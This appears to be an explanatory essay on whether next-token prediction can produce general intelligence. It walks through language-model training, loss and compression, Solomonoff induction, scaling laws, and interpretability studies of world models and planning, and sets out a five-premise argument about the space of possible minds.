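# Can next-token prediction produce general intelligence, and what would that show about the space of possible minds?

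## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Its developers start with a network whose settings are random, show it an enormous amount of text, and repeatedly adjust the settings so that it gives more probability to what actually came next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models that began this way. Nobody programmed these systems' abilities by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, such systems converse fluently in many languages, write and debug software, and perform at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions.

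Some people conclude from this history that if guessing the next word was enough to produce general intelligence, then general intelligence must be easier to produce than almost anyone thought, and the minds that evolved on Earth must be a small sample of possible minds. This argument combines several claims from machine learning, psychology and philosophy, and it is easy to accept or reject them all together without noticing that they are separate. To tell them apart, we need some terms, which this section introduces by following one model from raw text to the point where it can do a job on a computer.

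### From raw text to a working agent

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models and their training data, logs and code. The largest has about 375 billion weights. Weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network, a program built from layers of simple linked units. Training a model means changing its weights.

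Before any training, a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, the units the model reads and writes. It keeps common words whole and breaks rarer ones into fragments. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) split the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens: "Lei", "den", the four remaining words and the full stop. Fragments are a compromise between whole words and single letters. A vocabulary of whole words would be impractically large and would still lack any word that never appeared in training, while single letters would make every text several times longer. The largest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. In models that handle pictures or sound, a token can also be a patch of an image or a slice of audio.

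Strictly speaking, a *language model* is a function that assigns a probability to any sequence of tokens. It gets there by multiplication:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A program that can predict these probabilities can therefore calculate the probability of a whole text. It can also generate text by picking a token according to the predicted probabilities, adding it to the end of the text, and predicting again. Models that generate text this way are *autoregressive*.

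Training by *next-token prediction* doesn't require anyone to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next tokens. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). After the words "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", a good model should give high probability to "deserved" or "expected" and very little to "apocalypse". Suppose "deserved" is a single token, that it came next in the text, and that the model had given it a probability of one quarter. The surprise, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, which is 2. A probability of one half would have meant 1 bit. A new model that gave equal probability to every token in K2-Horizon's vocabulary would score about 18 bits on each token. The *loss* is the average surprise over the text, and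 training lowers it. Back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer then changes the weights slightly.

*Pretraining* repeats that step across a huge body of data. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. The team's software generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, including worked solutions and rewritten documents. A further stage, which the team calls mid-training, continues pretraining with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, and extends the amount of text the model can take in at once to 512,000 tokens. The mid-training data include agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a model using tools to complete a task. With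 synthetic text and agent trajectories in the data, the model learns to predict much more than what people wrote on the internet.

The result is a *base model*, which can make a poor assistant. For *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small and very old base model. Instead of answering, GPT-2 continued the sentence in the tone of a history book, with invented details about a president who had resigned under fire. In its training text, a phrase like that is probably followed by more description of the person far more often than by a name.

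*Post-training* covers all later training and uses two different methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations of the behaviour they want, and the model learns to predict them token by token, much as before. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces a whole answer or series of actions without a text to copy, something scores the result, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that this method is attractive because it is usually easier to tell whether an output is good than to write a good one.

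The score can come from people who compare answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, judges that training with automatic checks became the major new stage in 2025. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, he adds that models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps without being told to.

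The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five versions of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included abstaining when appropriate). Each version acted in an environment such as a search engine, a simulated user, or a sandbox (an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm), and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model in a few minutes and finished with supervised fine-tuning aimed at the remaining weaknesses.

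All this takes little time compared with pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that another fully open model took about 47 days of training for the base model and about 9 for post-training, at a total cost of roughly $2.75 million. But people disagree sharply about which stage the abilities come from, and training time is a poor guide to the answer.

After post-training, the model still only turns tokens into tokens, so it cannot open a file by itself. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. If a user wants a bug fixed, the harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the text and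 calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes that the job is finished. A model working in such a loop is an *agent*.

While Piper was writing her article, she told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that a video game she was modifying had crashed. It found the screenshot of the error on her desktop, read the message and repaired the code while she kept working.

For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses "scaffolding" for much the same software, distinguishes the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that includes several models, web access and a chat interface. Many claims about the intelligence of "AI" are about systems, while the argument about next-token prediction starts from how developers train the model.

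### The five premises

With the vocabulary in place, the argument comes to five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion.

1. Today's systems owe their abilities to next-token prediction.
2. That objective has no ceiling at human level.
3. The resulting systems are generally intelligent.
4. So simple an objective, so unlike natural selection, reached general intelligence, so general intelligence is not hard to reach.
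5. Therefore the space of possible minds is large.

The *objective* is the quantity that training pushes up or down, in this case the loss. It is simple in the sense that one line of mathematics defines it, but the training recipe around it is not simple, and the K2 Team's account of theirs runs past 130 pages. *General intelligence* is, roughly, broad cognitive competence, and *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a machine that has it. Some definitions are stricter than others, and whether premise 3 holds depends a good deal on which one a person picks. The *space of possible minds* is the set of all minds that could exist, arranged by similarity. Human minds take up some region of it, and the minds of other animals lie at various distances from that region.

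The premises can fail separately. Premise 1 is false if reinforcement learning produced most of the systems' capability. The systems would be just as capable, but premise 4 would be about the wrong objective. Premise 2 could be false and premise 3 still true, since a system that could never rise above the human level might still be generally intelligent. Conversely, prediction might have no ceiling in principle while today's systems lack something that general intelligence requires. A person who accepts the first three premises can still reject the fourth. They could argue that the objective was simple but the training data was not, because so much of the text came from minds that natural selection had already produced.

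Premises 4 and 5 are the easiest to confuse. Premise 4 is about *reachability*, which is how likely a realistic search, such as evolution or a training run, is to arrive at a given kind of mind. Premise 5 is about how much variety the space of possible minds contains. The space could contain an immense range of minds, nearly all of them beyond the reach of any feasible search. Or general intelligence could be easy to reach because very different learning processes end up with similar structures and abilities, a tendency called *convergence*. In that case, the generally intelligent part of the space might be rather small. Premise 5 therefore doesn't follow from premise 4 alone, and its "therefore" needs separate support.

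### Who accepts and who rejects them

People who defend one part of the argument often don't defend the rest. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy asserts premise 5 outright, describing animal intelligence as a single point or a little cloud in a large space. He bases this on a comparison between the pressures that shaped animals and those that shape language models, and does not claim that general intelligence was easy to reach. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, is the best-known defence of premise 3. They argue that current language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Belkin also leans toward premise 5, speaking of "more kinds of minds than we had previously entertained" in an account of the comment by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego.

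People who are equally impressed by the systems disagree about premise 1. Piper credits almost all of the systems' intelligent behaviour to the training that comes after next-token prediction. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an Astral Codex Ten post replying to the debate over her article, Scott Alexander calls next-token prediction the most powerful of the learning algorithms that formed the systems, though he denies that it describes how they think. Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, has given a reason to take premise 2 seriously, arguing that predicting text well enough requires understanding the world that produced it. But according to Mitchell, he has also said that today's models generalize dramatically worse than people do.

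Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the broadest rejection. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he dismissed the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence, which rules out premises 2 and 3. He added that human-like AI is "almost certainly much harder than we think", which contradicts premise 4. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, and his company has raised over $1 billion to build them.

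Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's claims, makes a narrower objection, to premise 3. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the *Nature* comment, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that high scores on tasks do not amount to general intelligence.

Mitchell doubts that training on language alone can give a system humanlike understanding. Her evidence is *jagged ability*, meaning that these systems do well on some tasks but fail at others that people find similar or easier. She concludes that any internal models of the world they have are unlike ours. This counts against premise 3 on many definitions of general intelligence. It doesn't count against premise 5, and might even support it if such a system counts as a mind.

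## What predicting the next token demands of a system

Premise 2 is that next-token prediction has no ceiling at human level. This could be true of a perfect predictor, yet we could learn little from it about the models that companies train. This section therefore examines first what the loss rewards, and then how much of that a real training run can achieve.

### The loss in numbers

Taking logarithms turns the product that gives the probability of a whole text into a sum:

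−log₂ P(x₁, …, xₙ) = −log₂ P(x₁) − log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the surprise at one token. If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01, the product is 0.00125 and the total surprise is 1 + 2 + 6.64 = 9.64 bits, which makes the loss about 3.2 bits per token. Surprise grows without limit as the probability of the true token approaches zero, so a model that is confident and wrong scores very badly.

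Under this rule, accurate probabilities give the lowest average loss. Suppose a certain phrase is followed by "tea" three times in four and "coffee" once in four. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.81 bits. The loss rises to 1 bit if the model gives each word one half, and to 0.94 bits if it gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10%. The 0.81 bits are the *entropy* of the next word, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model. The measured loss estimates the *cross-entropy*, the average loss when the text comes from one set of probabilities and the predictions from another. Cross-entropy can never be lower than entropy. The mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, treats the loss as a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the distribution of real text.

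### Prediction as compression

In 1948, in the paper that founded information theory, Claude Shannon tied prediction to the length of messages. To see how much of English a simple statistical model could capture, he opened a book at random, read until he came to a given word, wrote down the word after it, and then repeated the process with that word. One result begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". This method is next-token prediction with one word of context. Counting which words follow a phrase doesn't work for longer contexts, because most sensible phrases have never occurred before. When Williamson was writing, Google could not find the words "tickled an echidna" anywhere. In 1951 Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and he used the number of guesses to estimate the entropy of English.

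A method called *arithmetic coding* links prediction to compression. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece that belongs to the actual first token, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The three-token text above ends up with an interval 0.00125 wide. A sender can transmit the text as a binary fraction that picks out that interval, which takes 11 bits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every token. The code is never more than about two bits longer than the total loss, however long the text, so lowering the loss and shortening the compressed text are the same goal.

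In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, as a compressor. It compressed a sample of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, against 32.3% for the standard program gzip. More surprisingly, although it had been trained mainly on text, it also beat formats designed for images and audio. It compressed fragments of photographs to 48.0%, against 58.5% for PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0%, against 30.3% for FLAC. (These figures come from the paper's full results; the abstract gives lower ones for Chinchilla.) The percentages exclude the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. With the model included, a one-gigabyte sample takes up about 140 gigabytes after compression.

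*Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) later tested the same method on a wider range of recordings and found that FLAC compressed better in nearly all cases. On one set of bird recordings, FLAC shrank the files about sixfold and the language model about fourfold. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 13 billion weights often made compression worse. Learning to predict text evidently teaches a model some patterns that carry over to other data, but it doesn't produce a universal compressor.

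### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff gave an answer to how well anything could predict with unlimited computing power. His method, now called *Solomonoff induction*, uses every program that could make predictions about a sequence. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. After each new symbol, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program had given to that symbol. The forecast for the next symbol is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

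A toy version needs only two programs. One is 5 bits long and treats every symbol as a coin flip. The other is 10 bits long and predicts that 0 and 1 will strictly alternate. The coin-flip program starts with 32 times the other's weight. Each symbol that fits the alternation halves the coin-flip program's weight and leaves the other's unchanged, while a symbol that broke the pattern would eliminate the alternation program. After five symbols that fit, the two programs have equal weight, and after ten the alternation program has 32 times the weight of the coin-flip program.

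Delétang and colleagues give a short proof of why this is such a good way to predict. The mixture contains every program q, with a weight of at least 2 to the minus its length, so the probability S that the mixture gives to a text satisfies

−log₂ S(text) ≤ −log₂ q(text) + length of q

The total loss of Solomonoff's method is at most that of the best program plus the number of bits it takes to write that program down. If the best predictor of a text were a program of a million bits, Solomonoff's method would do worse by at most a thousandth of a bit per token over a billion tokens. The guarantee applies to every possible program, including any that would predict the results of experiments better than all human scientists, so the ideal predictor is not limited to human ability.

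Nobody can run it, though. Calculating the weights exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually produce the observed text and which will run forever without doing so, and no general procedure can tell them apart (Chedid, 2026, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*). A computer can only approximate the weights from below, raising its estimate as it runs more programs for longer. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts a single network in small steps and never searches through all programs.

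### Harder to predict than to write

Predicting text can require more ability than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) to dispute the common inference that a model trained on human text can become at best as clever as the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 83 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8051, 83, 97". A model predicting this line is given 8051 and has to find 83, after which 97 follows by simple division. With much larger primes, the line is still quick to write, but finding the factors can take an enormous amount of computation. A model could therefore keep lowering its loss on this page long after it had matched the writer's arithmetic.

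*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the criminal's name when the book reveals it, a model must have worked out the answer from the evidence, whereas the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards. But a model can lower its loss on that name without solving the mystery. If it treated five suspects as equally likely, its loss would be 2.3 bits. A model that had learned only that detective writers seldom make the first suspect guilty would do better.

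In other cases the writer never knew the answer. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post from the summer of 2026, gives the hypothetical example of doctors who record case histories of a new disease they don't understand. They write that a patient arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. To predict the fever reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease. Such cases support Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires understanding the world.

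Williamson hides one symbol in the middle of a proof from Robin Hartshorne's graduate textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. Most mathematicians could tell that the symbol must name a point, but even the whole paragraph doesn't show which point. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction necessarily has some sort of understanding. That seems true of a system that correctly predicts such symbols across many unfamiliar proofs. A low average loss is weaker evidence, because very few tokens are like this symbol. Apparent mastery can also mislead. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that chess models trained on next-token prediction seemed to have learned the rules until the researchers started games with random but legal moves.

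Finzi and colleagues tested how much harder it is to predict data than to produce it. They took random strings of 32 bits and applied four steps of Rule 30, which updates each bit from its neighbours. They then hid some of the original bits and trained a language model to predict the output from the rest. A few lines of code can produce this data, but predicting it well requires working out which hidden bits are consistent with the output so far. The model reached the best possible loss, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

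An easier version used sequences of eight symbols in which a table gave the chances of moving from each symbol to the next. The researchers showed the model only part of the table. It learned to use the rows it could see and to estimate the missing rows from the sequence, although the program that generated the data did not estimate anything. Prediction can therefore teach a system a method that its data source never used. When the method is hard to find, learning it can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

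A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accepts the lack of a ceiling but disputes the conclusions he draws from it. Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. The critic responds that brains also predict signals from the senses, and that predicting those perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Neither people nor GPTs come near perfection. Both have limited resources for reducing their errors, so we can infer little about what a limited system will learn from what the loss would reward in an unlimited one. For the same reason, the critic also rejects Yudkowsky's inference that GPTs would be unlikely to think as humans do. A later reviewer concluded that Yudkowsky had retreated to the weaker claim that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. That claim is true and is sufficient for premise 2.

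Another reply uses a variant of rock, paper, scissors to illustrate the problem. The player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so the best possible score is far beyond human ability. A program trained on this game could easily learn nothing about codes and win only a third of the time.

### Outplaying the players in the data

A system can also outperform its sources without solving anything they could not. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on records of games from the chess site Lichess. The models received the moves as text, with no board or rules, and learned to predict the next character. The researchers trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating, then had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The model trained on players rated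 up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. At temperature 1 a model plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely one. If weak players find the one good move in a position 40% of the time, and otherwise spread their choices evenly over six blunders, an accurate model gives the good move 40% and each blunder 10%. At temperature 1 it blunders as often as the players do, but near 0 it almost always plays the good move. The low temperature works like a vote among the players, in which the good move wins because their mistakes are split among different moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect model at temperature 1 can't beat the best player if every player is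 equally likely to have supplied any given move.

Two further results fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, as expected if it mainly helps the model avoid occasional blunders. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The moves in its data were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' errors are not random enough to cancel out. They also say the experiment gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

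*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, looked for other routes. The team built a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partly false beliefs about it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

- When each of 100 experts knew only a fifth of the facts and their errors were independent, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This is the averaging effect again.
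- When experts had specialities and wrote mostly about what they knew, the model came close to perfect accuracy, even though each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. Here the model learned whose answers to follow on each topic, which works even when the non-experts share the same misconception.
- Some questions required combining two facts that no single expert knew together. A model that answered directly got 34% of these right, against 20% for simple shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60%.

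A model can know more than any one author of its training text, since no person has read as much. Combining facts that no author had put together requires more than knowing many facts, and it was the hardest of the three for the models. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover discovering new skills. If "no ceiling" means more than humanity's pooled ability, Premise 2 has to include such discovery, so these experiments support only part of it.

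### From the ideal to a training run

Developers can forecast how the loss will fall as they train larger models on more text. The best-known formula comes from the 2022 DeepMind study that introduced Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. E is the part of the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and researchers usually interpret it as the entropy of the text.

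The constants that DeepMind first published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and found that the fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published values. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, when the team had probably run fewer than 500. The formula itself survived. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that a separate ambiguity about the sizes of the models hardly changed the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted 245 of the original results again and obtained

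L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 477.82 / N^0.3473 + 2143.62 / D^0.3672

although more flexible statistical methods predicted held-out results better. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, this gives a loss of about 1.926. Ten times the weights and ten times the data, which together require roughly a hundred times the computation, bring it to 1.865. (Scaling studies usually use natural logarithms, whose unit is about 1.44 bits.) Most of the loss is already E, and the part that can still fall shrinks slowly.

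E may partly reflect the limits of the models it was fitted to, so it shouldn't be read as a limit on intelligence. The factors of a large number are completely determined by the number, so in principle they add no entropy to the text, but they look random to any predictor that can't do the factoring. Finzi and colleagues build their theory on the point that how much of a text is noise depends on the predictor's computing power. If the fitted models all failed on the same hard tokens, E would include those failures, and nothing in the curve would distinguish them from real randomness.

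The loss is also a poor guide to what a model has learned. Finzi and colleagues trained chess models on the same games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. The second format was harder to predict, and models trained on it ended with a higher loss, but they did better when the researchers later taught them to judge which side was ahead.

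Average loss may reveal little about whether a model can reason. Suppose that one token in 10,000 requires hard reasoning, and that being able to do it lowers a model's loss by 5 bits on each of those tokens. Its average loss then falls by only 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0005 bits. The improvement in the example above, from 1.926 to 1.865, is more than a hundred times larger. A model could make all of that improvement by learning names, idioms and facts, without learning to do the reasoning.

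Rare tokens can still affect training. Ten trillion tokens would contain a billion such cases. Predicting them well could save 5 billion bits in total, so an ideal compressor would include even a very long program to do it. The error on each of these tokens is also large enough to change the weights noticeably. Whether these changes add up to a method of reasoning depends on whether each small step toward it improves prediction a little. In the geometry proof it probably does, since a model can learn first that the symbol names a point, then which points the proof uses, and then which one the argument requires. Half of a factoring procedure, however, may not improve prediction at all. So although the objective has no ceiling at human level, the argument from a perfect predictor does not show that a finite training run will find abilities above that level.

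Developers can change how often hard reasoning decides a token by changing the training text. If it decided one token in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the same skill would lower the average loss by 0.05 bits. The worked solutions that the K2 Team generated for pretraining plausibly make such tokens more common. Reinforcement learning puts even more weight on reasoning because it scores the final answer, so a single failed step can forfeit the whole reward.

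## How a trained predictor works inside, and whether one token at a time is a limit

People use "next-token predictor" to mean three different things: the training objective, the procedure of outputting one token at a time, and the internal computation that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token.

A language model's training objective, its output procedure and its internal computation can vary separately. People arguing about AI often conflate them, for instance by inferring that the computation is simple because the objective is. A developer can keep a model's weights and change the output procedure, say by generating ten answers and taking the most common one. Reinforcement learning changes the objective, while the model still produces one token at a time. Neither the objective nor the output procedure specifies the internal computation, which the model learns during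 training.

Scott Alexander argues in an Astral Codex Ten post that next-token prediction shaped the calculations inside a model without being their content. He compares the model to a human brain. Evolution selected human genes for survival and reproduction, but the genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting what they will sense next and adjusting their connections after mistakes. In AI, the companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predicting the senses. A child learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts how a teacher will finish "three plus three is". Yet a person doing a sum isn't thinking about predictions or reproduction.

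Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, make a similar point by jokingly calling humans "just next-child producers". But Alexander himself calls the version that pairs token prediction with reproduction "slightly off", because reproduction belongs to the outer process and token prediction to the inner one. Hussain and colleagues concede that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have favoured goals more conducive to cognition. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten adds that prediction leaves out people's motives for speaking and how they evaluate a sentence before saying it.

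The comparison does show that a simple objective doesn't imply a simple mechanism. It doesn't show what mechanism a particular model has, and neither does the label "stochastic parrot", which covers at least seven different claims according to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*. To identify the mechanism, researchers have to look inside the model.

### What researchers have found inside

Most large language models are *transformers*, networks that process text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A mechanism called *attention* lets later tokens use the activations of earlier ones. Researchers can read these numbers and change them while the model runs.

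*Emergent World Representations* (2022) began this work by training a small GPT on games of Othello, written as lists of moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves. That is hard to do from surface patterns, because each move flips some of the opponent's discs and so changes which moves are legal. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations, and it was highly accurate. This showed that the activations contained the information, but not that the model used it. To test this, the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, and in some situations the model's moves changed to match.

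At first, only a fairly complex probe could read the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The model represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. Black's discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a simple probe looking for black discs fails. With the right labels, a weighted sum of the activations was enough to read the board, and the researchers could change the model's representation of the board by adding a list of numbers to the activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

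Othello models are small and specialised, but *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) studied how a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicts line breaks. Many documents limit line length, and a line break is a token like any other, so a good predictor has to detect when a line is full. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line ends after 42, with "also called". The word "tin" would fit, but if the next word is "aluminum", it needs nine characters including the space before it, one too many, so the model predicts a line break.

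The model receives only tokens, which don't show their length in characters. It adds up the lengths it has learned for them and represents the running total as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions of the activations. A single straight scale would not keep neighbouring counts distinct enough, and a separate dimension for each of 150 possible counts would be wasteful. Another curve represents the length of a full line. Attention rotates one curve against the other so that they line up when the total is near that length, which gives an estimate of the characters remaining. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to produce.

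When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations for the current count with those for another count, the model broke lines in different places. Removing the six dimensions made its line-break predictions much worse but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens, so the model evidently uses the curve for this task. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model through training and found that its line breaks became accurate as its counting curve formed. Next-token training thus produced a calculation that would be hard to guess from the objective.

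In 2025, Anthropic's researchers also tested whether the same model prepares for words beyond the next one. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations for "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the planned word had also influenced the words before it. In 25 other poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

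Training on the next token can produce planning because later positions use the activations of earlier ones. When the model makes an error on the rhyming word, training also adjusts the weights used in the calculation at the line break, and can strengthen whatever preparation there made the rhyme easier to predict.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that Anthropic's evidence came from a few examples and one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one rhyme and those ending in the other. Adding that difference at one token near the end of the first line switched the rhyme in most of the models.

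This result may have a simpler explanation that involves no planning. The change may only have altered how the model represented the last word of the first line, which the model could look back at when it reached the end of the second. So Maar and colleagues also took second lines that the models had written, removed the first lines and the final words, and had the models fill in the missing word. The models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that they had chosen the earlier words to fit it.

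Stricter tests find less planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* requires a plan to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that make it fit. By that standard, even large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. Next-token training can produce internal planning, but the planning found so far is short-range and varies a good deal between models.

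### The planets without Newton

An experiment with simulated planets shows that good prediction can coexist with a poor internal model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new systems (R² above 0.9999). Kepler could also predict orbits very well by treating them as ellipses, but Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and applied to other problems.

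Vafa and colleagues tested which kind of knowledge their model had by training it a little more on a new task and examining how it generalised. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to predict the force on a planet. They didn't rely on a probe because activations may contain many readable quantities, and a probe can't show which of them the model will use to learn a new task.

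The force predictions were poor. The researchers then used software that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. It found a different, meaningless law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The software found the correct law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

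The team ran a similar test on Othello. Models trained on the game tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, and sometimes reconstructed a board wrongly but got all its legal moves right. This is compatible with the earlier Othello results because the methods test different things. Probes test whether the board can be read from the model's activations, and editing those activations tests whether the model's moves depend on it. Further training on a new task tests what the model relies on to learn that task. A model could represent the board and use it to choose moves, but use it little when learning something new.

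*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit failure to the way the data was coded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a token. A model starts training with no information about which bins are neighbours, so it has to learn the layout of space before it can learn anything about distance. Liu and colleagues gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Models that could use the last 100 positions came to represent the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler did, while those that could use only the last two represented the force, with an R² of about 0.999.

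The ellipse models predicted better over long stretches, so prediction error gave no reason to prefer the Newtonian models. This limits Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires understanding the world behind the data. Prediction requires some model of that world, but several may predict equally well, and the network's design can determine which one it learns. Liu and colleagues used simpler data than Vafa's team and found the forces with probes, so their work doesn't show that the Newtonian models would pass Vafa's test of learning a new task.

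### The compounding-error argument

Other objections concern the output procedure. Producing one token at a time doesn't in itself restrict what a model can write. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) explains that the chain rule, which multiplies the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, works for any distribution of texts, including the texts of someone who plans everything in advance.

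Always choosing the most likely next token can miss a more likely text. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40%. "A" has ten equally likely continuations, while "B" has one with a probability of 90%. This rule leads to "A" and a text with a probability of 6%, although a text beginning with "B" has a probability of 36%. A developer can fix this without retraining the model by comparing the probabilities of whole texts.

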